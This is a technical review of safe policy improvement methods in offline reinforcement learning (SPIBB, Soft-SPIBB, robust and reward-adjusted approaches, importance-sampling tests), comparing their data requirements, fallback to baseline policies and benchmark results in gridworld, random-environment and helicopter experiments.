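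A rough calculation also shows why 50,000 trajectories may not be enough. Each step multiplies the final reward by 0.95, so the baseline's performance of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 steps to the goal, and the optimum of 0.6 to about 10. The log then has about 900,000 steps, or 9,000 for each state-action pair if spread evenly. This gives an error of about 0.07, so at every step the worst environment can move almost 4% of the probability from a good next state to a bad one. Over 10 steps, that disrupts nearly a third of the new policy's trajectories. In the baseline's best case, similar shifts help about half of its trajectories. Uncertainty of this size can easily hide the optimal policy's gain of 0.2 over the baseline.

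In practice, visits are spread very unevenly, and the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even large logs contain them only once or twice. Laroche and colleagues note that the largest error in the model was 2, the maximum possible, in all their experiments, so the theoretical guarantee for trusting the estimated model was useless.

They also ran the robust method without its safety test, and its policies were worse than the unconstrained learner's, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The policies often stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was plenty of data, instead of heading for the goal. Laroche and colleagues suggest that the method treated the centre as having a guaranteed reward of zero and the squares near the goal as risky. A policy that never reaches the goal is much worse than the baseline, so rejecting it was correct. In many of these cases, the method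 kept the baseline because its search had found nothing better.

The reward-adjusted method also failed its safety test every time. For this gridworld, Laroche and colleagues calculate that the theory requires a penalty of about 100/√N for an action with N visits. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal, so the penalty for taking an action once is smaller than that reward only if the action has more than 10,000 visits.

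They therefore tried penalties much smaller than the theory prescribes and skipped the safety test. A penalty of 0.003/√N, about 33,000 times smaller than the theoretical one, worked well on average, although an occasional run on a small log was catastrophic. At 0.002/√N the method behaved like the unconstrained learner, and at 0.004/√N it became too cautious to approach the goal. In the larger benchmark of randomly generated environments, both methods again failed their safety tests every time.

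These fallback rates come from one research group, which ran the methods as competitors to its own. The calculations above suggest that the result isn't just due to how the group implemented the methods, although the rate could be lower on a problem with fewer states or a much worse baseline policy.

### Tighter error regions

Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the region doesn't need to contain the true environment. A lower bound on one policy's performance only requires protection against errors that make that policy look better than it is, whereas a confidence region protects against errors in every direction, for every policy.

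The RSVF method starts from a prior belief about the transition probabilities and updates it with the data. It builds a region just large enough to give a safe lower bound for the current estimate of each state's value. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case return over that region, which gives new state values. If the bound isn't safe for these values too, RSVF enlarges the region and repeats the process until the bound holds.

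Petrik and Russell generated 200 datasets of each size for a problem with a single action leading to five possible states, and computed 95% lower bounds. The bounds from the standard region never exceeded the true value, so they were far too cautious. Those from RSVF exceeded it about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem with several states, RSVF's bounds were much tighter than the standard region's over 100 repetitions, but they never exceeded the true value, so they were still stricter than necessary. The guarantee also depends on the prior being reasonable. Petrik and Russell measured how close the bounds were to the true optimum and didn't compare policies with a baseline, so the effect on the fallback rate is unknown.

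*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor 2^|X| by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the visitor went to state 1 and, if not, whether they went to state 2. Each question has only two answers, so the exponential factor becomes a constant. There are more questions than state-action pairs, but their number enters the formula only through its logarithm.

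They calculate how many visits to each state-action pair would guarantee that SPIBB loses at most 0.1 in performance, with 90% confidence. For 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and performance of at most 1, their formulas give:

| States | Standard region, visits per pair | Yes-or-no version, visits per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

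The saving is large for big problems, but the data required still far exceeds any realistic log. Wienhöft and colleagues call these amounts infeasible in practice, even with a tighter version that computes an exact interval for each yes-or-no question. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also favors exact intervals for two-outcome transitions, because the standard region is never tighter. For the 25-state gridworld, the yes-or-no version roughly halves the data needed. If the robust test gained as much, the log size below which it always failed might drop from 50,000 trajectories to about 25,000, which is still more than the 10,000 in the largest log of the main 2019 comparison.

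Knowing the environment's structure can save much more data. In a gridworld where the chance of slipping is the same on every square, data from all 25 squares could go into one estimate. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses known relationships like this between transition probabilities, and also removes actions that can't be useful before learning starts. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen report that this makes safe policy improvement several orders of magnitude more data-efficient with the same guarantees. As with the battery's physics in the energy problem, someone has to know the structure in advance. If the chance of slipping actually differs between squares, the pooled estimate can look precise but be wrong, and the region may no longer contain the true environment.

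## Does falling back state by state avoid the problem?

Falling back state by state avoids accepting or rejecting every change at once, as a safety test on the whole policy does. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, keeps the baseline only where the log has little data, and it can start changing the policy elsewhere after a few dozen trajectories. But to do this it uses a data threshold hundreds of thousands of times lower than its safety theorem requires, so the evidence that it is safe on small logs comes from simulations.

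### How SPIBB builds a policy

SPIBB first marks every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ observations as uncertain. It then builds a model of the environment from the log, as the worst-case methods do, and improves the policy in rounds until the policy stops changing. In each round, it computes the value of every action, meaning the expected return in the model from taking that action and then following the current policy. In each state, it then copies the baseline's probabilities for the uncertain actions and gives the remaining probability to the highest-value action among the rest. Laroche and colleagues prove that this process ends at the best policy in the model among those that copy the baseline on the uncertain pairs.

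They call the copying "baseline bootstrapping", which has nothing to do with the bootstrap that resamples data. They illustrate one round with a state that has four actions, where the log contains too few examples of actions 1 and 4:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
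| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Actions 2 and 3 have 0.7 of the baseline's probability between them, and SPIBB moves all of it to action 3. An unconstrained learner would always choose action 4, which has the highest estimated value. SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 because that estimate may be due to chance. For the same reason, it leaves action 1, which has the lowest estimate, at 0.1. If the estimates are right, the average value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under SPIBB.

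The looser variant may give an uncertain action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. Here it drops action 1 and gives its probability to action 3, which raises the average value to 3.2. The safety theorem doesn't cover this variant, yet it was safer and better than the standard version in most of the experiments. A reasonable baseline tends to choose good actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often bad, and dropping them is usually right even with little evidence. When Laroche and colleagues generated the log with a random policy instead, the standard version was slightly better.

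SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have enough data. If only one does, that action keeps the probability it already had. The looser variant can change the policy with just one such action, because it can take probability from the uncertain ones.

### Fallback as a share of state-action pairs

SPIBB returns a policy on every run, so the closest equivalent to a fallback rate is the share of state-action pairs on which that policy copies the baseline. In the four-action state, it copies the baseline on two of the four pairs, or 50%. But the baseline chooses those two actions only 30% of the time, so SPIBB could change the other 70% of its choices.

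The share depends heavily on how the baseline distributes its choices. In the 5×5 gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, a trajectory under the baseline has about 18 steps. If these were spread evenly over the 25 squares, each square would get 0.72 visits per trajectory. The number of trajectories before a pair's average count reaches the threshold would then be:

| Baseline's probability for the action | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 8.2 million |
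|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 | 70 | 28 million |
| 0.05 | 140 | 560 | 230 million |
| 0.005 | 1,400 | 5,600 | 2.3 billion |

With 100 trajectories and a threshold of 20, SPIBB could choose freely among the baseline's common actions but would copy the baseline on the rare ones. If the baseline almost never takes the best action, SPIBB needs thousands of trajectories before it can choose that action more often. A test on the whole policy also works poorly in this case, because a rare action gets a large importance weight.

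Laroche and colleagues plot the performance of the resulting policies, but not the share of state-action pairs for which SPIBB copied the baseline. Performance close to the baseline's could therefore mean that SPIBB copied nearly everything or that its changes had little effect.

### Eight million visits in theory, twenty in practice

The last column of the table uses the threshold that the theory requires. Laroche and colleagues start from a result by Petrik and his co-authors, which gives the number of visits to every pair that would make even an unconstrained learner safe:

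N∧ = ( 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

where V is the largest possible return, ζ is the loss the user tolerates, γ is the discount, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the gridworld, with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, returns of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. The result is about 8.2 million visits to each pair. Even if visits were spread evenly over all 100 pairs, the log would need about 46 million trajectories. The largest log in the main experiments had 10,000.

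SPIBB's own theorem covers logs in which only some pairs reach the threshold. It limits the loss to

ζ = ( 4V / (1 − γ) ) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

where the estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline that the model predicts. Without any estimated gain, a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 33 million visits, four times as many as the first formula. Laroche and colleagues suspect that one step of their proof doubles the error unnecessarily, which would account for the factor of four, but they haven't proved the tighter version. An estimated gain of 0.2, the whole distance from the baseline to the optimum, would lower the requirement to 3.6 million.

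The main experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20, and the appendix adds 5, 50 and 100. With N∧ = 20, the first term of the theorem is 128. The baseline's performance is 0.4, so no policy can lose more than 0.4, and a guarantee that the loss stays below about 128 rules out no policy. Ignoring the estimated gain, the threshold would have to exceed 2 million for the theorem to rule out even the worst possible policy.

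The theorem has an advantage over importance sampling for long trajectories. If V stays the same, the number of required visits grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Doubling that number of steps from 20 to 40 quadruples the required visits, whereas importance sampling can need twice as much data for every additional step.

The proof also assumes that the baseline generated the log. It treats the copied choices as part of the environment's randomness, leaving only decisions among well-observed actions. The log contains the effects of the copied choices in the right proportions only if the baseline made them. A company that changed its policy halfway through collecting the log would therefore lose the formal guarantee, although the gridworld experiment with a random policy suggests that the method may still work.

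### Why such small thresholds worked

In the gridworld, the program moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time, to either side 10% of the time each, and in the opposite direction 5% of the time. The goal is in the top right corner. Away from the walls, the action "left" brings the program closer to the goal 15% of the time, when it slips up or right. If the log contains this action only once in some square, there is a 15% chance that the model will show it always moving towards the goal. With 100 state-action pairs, a few such errors are likely, and an unconstrained learner chooses those actions because they have the highest estimated values.

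Ten observations remove most of this danger. The chance that "left" appears to move towards the goal in at least half of ten observations is about 1%. The estimates are still too rough to rank two similar actions reliably, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. A threshold of 10 or 20 therefore prevents the catastrophic errors, even though it gives far less precision than the theorem requires for every pair at once.

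The results fit this explanation. Laroche and colleagues measured safety by the 1% CVaR, the average performance of the worst 1% of runs. In the gridworld, it was no lower than the baseline's performance for both versions of SPIBB, except for the standard version with a low threshold on logs of 10 trajectories. Where this held, fewer than 1% of runs did worse than the baseline, well within the usual 5% limit. With a threshold of 20, both versions were safe on small logs and near-optimal on large ones.

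Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, and baselines of varying quality. A baseline with η = 0.1 is a tenth of the way from a uniformly random policy to the best one, and one with η = 0.9 is nine tenths of the way. With the poor baseline, SPIBB was too conservative on small logs but caught up on larger ones. With the good baseline, it was the only method in the comparison that they considered safe. They accept some loss in this case, and describe a normalised performance of −0.5 as still good. That score means losing half the baseline's remaining distance to the optimum, so at η = 0.9 the policy falls from 90% to 85% of the way.

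In a third task, a program steers a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously, so no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced visit counts with pseudo-counts. Each recorded use of an action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. Twenty recorded uses at a distance of 0.5 count as 10 visits. For each setting, they trained a neural network 300 times on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Average performance was significantly above the baseline's with any threshold of at least 1, and the mean of the worst 10% of runs was above the baseline's with a threshold of at least 8. The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks or pseudo-counts, so the evidence here is purely experimental.

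The threshold is hard to choose with only a single log. A website's owner can't try several values and see which are safe, as an experimenter with a simulator can, and the theorem gives no usable way to turn a 5% error limit into a number of visits. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* notes that studies commonly set the threshold by hand instead of using the sample sizes from the theory.

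### Soft-SPIBB and the error budget

A hard threshold treats 19 visits and 20 visits very differently when N∧ is 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for each state. The new policy π has to satisfy

Σ e(x, a) × | π(a|x) − π_b(a|x) | ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions, e(x, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and ε is the budget. Changing the probability of a rarely tried action uses up the budget quickly, while changing a well-observed one costs little.

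Suppose the baseline chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and B looks better. Let the error be 2 divided by the square root of the number of visits, and let the budget be 0.12. In a state with 125 visits, A has about 100 and B about 25, so their errors are 0.2 and 0.4. Moving probability m from A to B costs 0.6m, and the budget allows m = 0.2. The highest probability that each method can give to B is then:

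| Visits to the state | SPIBB with N∧ = 30 | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 125 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 12,500 | 1 | 1 |

The approximate algorithm, which Nadjahi and colleagues recommend, takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest gain in estimated value per unit of error. It repeats this until it has used up the error budget or has no better action to move probability to. An exact version solves a linear programme in every state, but it was much slower and only slightly better on average.

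The formal guarantee is no more useful than SPIBB's at these settings. If the algorithm runs for only one round of improvement with a budget of ε, the loss is at most εV/(1 − γ). The best budgets in the experiments were between 0.5 and 2, so with returns of at most 1 and a discount of 0.95, this bound is between 10 and 40. A bound of 0.1 would require a budget of 0.005. The theorem for the full algorithm is weaker, because its bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) instead of linearly, and it needs an extra assumption about how errors carry over from one state to the next.

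In randomly generated environments with 50 states and a good baseline (η = 0.9), the approximate algorithm was clearly better than SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the worst 0.1% of runs, Nadjahi and colleagues found their method slightly unsafe only when η = 0.9 and there were fewer than 20 trajectories. The single-round version, which has the stronger guarantee, was no safer in practice and did worse on large logs. The logs came from environments with a second, easier goal, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the earlier SPIBB experiments.

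### When nobody recorded the baseline

State-wise fallback copies the baseline's probabilities, so it requires access to them. A hospital's records show which treatments doctors chose, but not the policy behind the choices. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates that policy from the log. If doctors gave a drug to 6 of 10 patients in the same state, the estimated probability is 0.6. For states that never occur in the log, the estimate gives every action the same probability.

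They prove that any method with a safety guarantee for a known baseline also has one with an estimated baseline, but with an extra loss of up to

( 2R / (1 − γ) ) × √( ( 3 |X| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′) ) / 2N )

where R is the largest reward for one step, N is the number of trajectories and δ′ is an additional allowance for error. The total probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, R = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra loss is about 5 for a log of 10,000 trajectories. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million.

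Raising N∧ doesn't reduce this term, because the policy being copied may be wrong. Simão and colleagues point out that without such a term, someone could claim that an optimal policy had generated an empty log and receive a guarantee of doing at least as well as that policy.

Their helicopter experiment is unusual because it reports how many runs beat the true baseline. They generated 1,000 logs of each size and compared a known baseline with two estimates, one from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions and one from pseudo-counts. The shares of runs that performed better than the true baseline's average were:

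| Method | Baseline it copies | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural network estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-count estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural network estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-count estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give a fallback rate. Each evaluation in the simulator is slightly noisy, so a run that copied the baseline exactly would beat its average about half the time. The true baseline scored 49.9% in this comparison.

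SPIBB with the pseudo-count estimate scored 51.4% on the smaller logs, about the same as an exact copy of the baseline, but it was copying a poor estimate of the baseline. That estimate averaged 1.22, against 2.27 for the true baseline, and improvements elsewhere made up for most of the difference. A tenth of SPIBB's runs still scored below 1.73, compared with 2.22 for the true baseline, so many of the returned policies were substantially worse.

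Even with a known baseline, about 7% of SPIBB's runs on 3,000 steps performed below the baseline's average, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Those runs used a pseudo-count threshold of 1, the setting that worked best, but the method doesn't tie that threshold to an error limit.

In random environments with 50 states, the loss from estimating the baseline was much smaller. Average performance was slightly higher with the estimate than with the true baseline. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors in the estimate can help, because the new policy benefits in states where the estimate chooses good actions too often and can learn to avoid states where it chooses bad ones too often. On small logs, however, the worst 1% of runs were worse with the estimate than with the true baseline.

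### Getting more from each visit

Most later work tries to bring the theoretical requirement closer to realistic logs. The yes-or-no bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues help only a little in the 25-state gridworld. Even their tightest version, with exact intervals, requires about 13 million visits per pair at 95% confidence. At a threshold of 20, it lowers the limit on the loss from 128 to about 63, which is still too high to rule out any possible loss.

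The 2025 work on parametric structure saves far more data by comparing the pooled visits of related state-action pairs with the threshold. The algorithm needs to know which pairs share transition probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. In the gridworld, apart from complications at the walls, visits to all 100 pairs can count towards one estimate, so an action that the baseline almost never takes can reach the threshold as quickly as a common one.

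The experiments included this gridworld and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with predictable habits. Across 1,024 runs per setting, pooling reduced the data needed in both by a factor of more than 100. In theory, pooling would cut the 46 million trajectories needed for a threshold of 8.2 million to about 455,000, which is still 45 times the size of the largest log that Laroche and colleagues used.

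The algorithm decides which actions to drop in advance by first computing, for each state, the return the program can guarantee if every uncertain transition goes as badly as possible. It then computes the best return each action could lead to if everything went well. If that is below the guaranteed return, no optimal policy uses the action, and the algorithm drops it. In one of the paper's examples, the program can guarantee a return of 0, while an alternative action leads to states worth at most −191 and −195. This step cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 in two of the five tasks, a taxi simulation and a version of Pac-Man, and had no effect in the other three. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen also tried a more exact method based on a logic solver, but one solver took 6 hours to establish that the method couldn't remove any actions in the gridworld, and another stopped without an answer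 after 12 hours.

Pooling can hurt performance on small logs, because a wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In the taxi task, the rock-paper-scissors game and a resource-gathering task, some runs performed worse than the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than with standard SPIBB. These runs used a threshold of 200, ten times the highest value in the main SPIBB gridworld results. Raising it to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors made the drops smaller, and pooling still needed less data.

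Engelen and his co-authors note that all the drops were within the loss the theorem allows. In rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200, the theorem allows a loss of 41.36. A player gains or loses at most one point in each of the 20 rounds, so the largest possible drop, from winning every round to losing every round, is 40.

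## How much data do certified methods need to match an unconstrained learner?

On a small log, a method with a safety test can match an unconstrained learner by keeping the baseline policy, because the unconstrained learner's policies are often no better than the baseline. Near-optimal performance takes much more data. A plot of average performance can make this difference hard to see, so it helps to distinguish three log sizes: those at which a method first accepts a change, matches the unconstrained learner's average performance, and comes close to the optimum.

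### When the two averages are equal

Suppose a method has a fallback rate of f, and the policies it accepts gain g over the baseline on average. Its average gain over all logs is then (1 − f) × g. If the unconstrained learner gains u on average from logs of the same size, the two methods are equal when

1 − f = u / g

If u is zero or negative, a method that always keeps the baseline already does at least as well as the unconstrained learner.

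In the gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, the baseline has a performance of 0.4 and the optimum is 0.6. Suppose that on 80% of logs the unconstrained learner finds a policy with a performance of 0.55, and on the other 20% it finds one that never reaches the goal and scores 0. Its average is 0.44. A method that accepts the 0.55 policy on 30% of logs and keeps the baseline on the rest averages 0.445, so it matches the unconstrained learner with a fallback rate of 70% and no run below 0.4.

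The log size at which this happens depends heavily on the unconstrained learner. In the earlier website example, the candidate has a gain of 0.1, σ is 1 and δ is 0.05. If the search always finds this candidate, the test accepts it in half of the runs with a log of about 340 trajectories, and in 95% of runs with about 1,350. The two averages are equal at these sizes:

| Unconstrained learner's average gain | Log size at which the test matches it |
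|---|---|
| 0 or less | Any |
| 0.03 | 160 |
| 0.06 | 450 |
| 0.09 | 1,070 |

If the unconstrained learner found the full gain every time, the test's average would approach the learner's from below and never exceed it. All versions of the 2015 method reached an optimal policy in Mountain Car with 5,000 trajectories. That figure is therefore an example of the last of the three sizes, the data needed for near-optimal performance, and doesn't show when the method would have matched an unconstrained learner.

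### The 2019 gridworld benchmark

Laroche and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, with 100,000 runs at each of ten log sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. In each run, they trained a policy with every method on the same log and computed each policy's true performance.

The unconstrained learner estimates the environment from the frequencies in the log and finds the best policy for that estimate. If an action never occurs in the log in some state, the learner assumes the lowest possible return for it. Assuming the highest possible return instead gave awful results, because the learner then favored those actions.

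On average, the unconstrained learner improved on the baseline, but its performance didn't always rise with the size of the log and stayed well below the optimum. Laroche and colleagues trace this to the rare actions that even a large log contains only once or twice.

A rough calculation shows why more data doesn't simply remove the problem. An action that never occurs does no harm, since the learner assumes the worst about it. The danger starts when the action occurs once or twice, and it mostly ends after about ten occurrences. If each trajectory visits a square 0.72 times on average, the chance that the log contains an action exactly once or twice in that square is:

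| Baseline's probability for the action | 10 trajectories | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 30% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 4% | 30% | 28% |

A larger log makes one group of actions safe while rarer ones become dangerous, so the average can rise or fall between two log sizes, depending on how many actions the baseline takes with each probability. The 1% CVaR shows the damage more clearly, because the unconstrained learner sometimes did very badly even on very large logs.

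At δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%, the importance-sampling test was more conservative than the unconstrained learner on small logs and slightly better on large ones, though both stayed well short of the optimum. The test's worst 1% of runs were nearly safe. It seems to overtake the unconstrained learner somewhere between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, but this result doesn't show how much data a test would need at high confidence.

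At δ = 0.9, the test adds a margin to the candidate's estimated performance instead of subtracting one. Under the normal approximation, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline passes 90% of the time, compared with 5% at 95% confidence, and a candidate one standard error worse than the baseline still passes 61% of the time. Laroche and colleagues found the best average performance at δ = 1, where every candidate passes, but that setting was strongly unsafe on small logs. A test at 95% confidence would presumably have stayed closer to the baseline and needed more data to match the unconstrained learner, if it matched it at all within the log sizes they tried.

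The low confidence may also explain why they got about the same results whether the test used importance weights for whole trajectories, weights for single steps, or the doubly robust estimator. In Mountain Car, by contrast, Jiang and Li had found a large advantage for the doubly robust version. A less noisy estimate helps when the test subtracts a margin for noise. When the test adds a margin instead, noise makes a candidate more likely to pass, so a better estimator helps little.

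None of the other curves has a 95% certificate either. The curves for the robust and reward-adjusted methods leave out the safety test, which always failed, and SPIBB's thresholds are far too low for its theorem to apply. The benchmark is good evidence about which methods avoid bad policies in practice, but it doesn't show how much data a method needs to match the unconstrained learner while keeping a 5% error limit.

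The looser version of SPIBB and the reward-adjusted method had the best average performance, with standard SPIBB not far behind. But the reward-adjusted method's result depended on a finely tuned penalty, which Laroche and colleagues found by trying 21 values in the simulator.

### When a random policy collects the log

Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment with logs from a policy that chose every action with equal probability. The baseline and the threshold that policies had to beat stayed the same. The unconstrained learner now improved steadily as the log grew, and from 100 trajectories onwards it was safe even in the worst 1% of runs.

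The reason is coverage. If a move into a wall leaves the program where it is, a random policy needs about 107 steps on average to cross the grid from corner to corner, while the baseline needs about 18. A hundred random trajectories therefore contain about six times as much data as a hundred baseline trajectories, spread evenly over the four actions. Even in the two squares next to the goal, where a random trajectory spends little time, each action occurs about 50 times. In the baseline data, a rare action might not occur there at all.

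Counting data in trajectories hides this difference. Random data looks better partly because its trajectories have more steps, but six times as many baseline trajectories would still contain very few examples of the rarest actions.

The random log made the unconstrained learner safe, but the importance-sampling test had more trouble improving on the baseline than before. When the baseline generates the log, every trajectory has a weight of 1 under the baseline and close to 1 under a mixture near it. With a random log, the test has to reweight even the baseline's own choices and multiply the ratios over about a hundred steps, which makes it noisier.

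Both versions of SPIBB still beat the other methods, although neither was completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and a log of 20 trajectories or fewer. Few companies would let a random policy serve their customers long enough to collect such a log. But a company that already runs small randomised trials could train an ordinary learner on the results and have less need for a fallback.

### Good and bad baselines

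To vary the baseline's quality, Laroche and colleagues generated a new random environment for each run. Each baseline started as a softened version of the optimal policy, which favours better actions without always choosing the best one. They tuned this policy to perform halfway between the target and the optimum, then repeatedly picked a random state and moved a probability of 0.1 from its best action to another action until performance fell to the target.

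With a poor baseline (η = 0.1, a tenth of the way from random to optimal), the unconstrained learner and the reward-adjusted method had the best average performance and were also the safest. SPIBB caught up only on larger logs, because it copies the baseline, including its mistakes, where data are scarce.

With a good baseline (η = 0.9), the looser version of SPIBB had the best average performance, followed by the reward-adjusted method and then standard SPIBB, with the unconstrained learner close behind. In the worst 1% of runs, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe.

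| Experiment | Best on average | Best in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, log from the baseline | Looser SPIBB and reward-adjusted method | Looser SPIBB |
| Random environments, η = 0.1 | Unconstrained learner and reward-adjusted method | Unconstrained learner and reward-adjusted method |
| Random environments, η = 0.9 | Looser SPIBB | Both versions of SPIBB |

Part of this contrast comes from the normalised scale, on which a policy no better than random choice scores −0.11 with the poor baseline and −9 with the good one. With η = 0.9, a 5% share of such policies would lower the average score by 0.45, almost half of the possible gain. The scale reflects a real difference, since a company with a good policy has little to gain and a lot to lose. But it also means that the same learner, making the same errors, can look safe in one experiment and dangerous in the other.

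Certifying an improvement also takes more data when the baseline is better. Raising the baseline's quality from η = 0.1 to η = 0.9 shrinks the possible gain to a ninth, so with equal noise, certifying the full improvement takes 81 times as much data. A safety test is therefore most likely to fall back to the baseline when the baseline is good, which is also when the test is most valuable.

The paper's main text gives these environments 50 states, but its appendix gives 25. With twice as many states, a log of the same length has about half as many examples of each state-action pair, so the log sizes on the plots could be off by a factor of about two. The ranking of the methods is probably less sensitive to this, since Laroche and colleagues report that changing the size of the environment made little difference in preliminary runs.

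The ranking depends on where the log comes from. Nadjahi and colleagues also set η = 0.9, but their logs came from environments with a second, easier goal. The unconstrained learner and the reward-adjusted method had the best averages, ahead of every version of SPIBB, though neither was safe. The importance-sampling test did poorly even after they tuned its settings. The easier goal probably leaves more room to improve on a policy built for the old one, which would make this closer to a poor-baseline experiment than the value of η suggests.

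### The helicopter task

An unconstrained learner can also do worse than the baseline on average, in which case a certified method can match it at any log size by keeping the baseline. The unconstrained learner did worse than the baseline in the helicopter task of Laroche and colleagues, with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. In that task, flying too fast gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Leaving the area at a distance d from the target corner gives a reward of 1/d − 4, limited to between −1 and 10, so the helicopter has to come within 0.25 of the corner for a positive reward.

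The unconstrained learner was DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the value of each action. It did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. At least one run in ten therefore produced a policy that failed in practically every test episode.

DQN's average performance is less certain. With logs of 10,000 steps, Laroche and colleagues report a mean of −0.5, and Nadjahi and colleagues report 0.22 on the same task. Both are far below the baseline's 2.27 in a later experiment by Simão and colleagues. Laroche and colleagues' 300 runs per setting used only 20 logs, with 15 training runs on each, and the quality of a log matters a great deal. On the single log they used for preliminary tests, DQN averaged 1.7, but the policies varied widely with the random numbers used in training. The version with SPIBB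 was stable on that log with a threshold of 4 or more.

Another helicopter experiment varied the amount of random noise, using logs of 10,000 steps. With less noise, the baseline got better and was harder to improve on. With more noise, every policy had difficulty reaching the target, but SPIBB still improved on the baseline. DQN did very badly at every noise level.

These results come from state-wise fallback. Laroche and colleagues didn't run the importance-sampling test on the helicopter, so the experiment doesn't show whether a test on the whole policy would have accepted any candidate. A method that rejected every candidate, and so kept the baseline, would still have beaten DQN.

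### Stronger learners make the comparison harder

Today's offline learners are more conservative than the ones in the 2019 benchmark. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes a common strategy of keeping the new policy close to actions that the data support. Some learners penalise the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour, and others lower the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. Both methods make the learner less likely to choose an action that looks good because of one lucky outcome, the error that ruined many runs in the gridworld.

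A stronger unconstrained learner raises the average gain that a certified method has to match. In the website example, the test needs 160 trajectories to match an unconstrained learner with an average gain of 0.03, and 1,070 to match one with an average gain of 0.09. If careful learners recover most of the available gain on small logs, certified methods matched unconstrained learners early in older experiments partly because those learners were weak.

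Some of these learners come with a guarantee of their own. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a policy that follows an estimate of the baseline with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, its performance is no lower than

estimated baseline's performance + gain term − error term

The gain term grows with the distance between the learned policy and the estimated baseline, and the error term shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. The bound has the form of a safety guarantee but doesn't reject any policy. If λ is 1, the mixture is a copy of the estimated baseline and the gain term is zero, but the error term remains, so the theorem allows a loss even though no loss is possible. A website owner would also need to know a constant in the error term that depends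 on the rewards and transitions.

Researchers have mostly tested newer certified or partly certified methods against each other. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), a review that includes its own experiments, found that methods that penalise uncertain action values tend to perform better on average, while methods that restrict the policy tend to do better in the worst 1% of runs, especially when data are scarce. It concludes that the formal guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data. It also shows that the algorithms of Nadjahi and colleagues are not provably safe, contrary to the original paper, and proposes a corrected version that performs almost as well.

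Wienhöft and colleagues included the unconstrained learner when they reran the gridworld with the same baseline. They first ran SPIBB with a chosen threshold and calculated the loss that its theorem allowed. They then used their tighter bounds to find a lower threshold with the same allowed loss, and ran SPIBB again. The tightest version needed about half as much logged data as standard SPIBB to start improving on the baseline, and it also needed less to reach the optimum.

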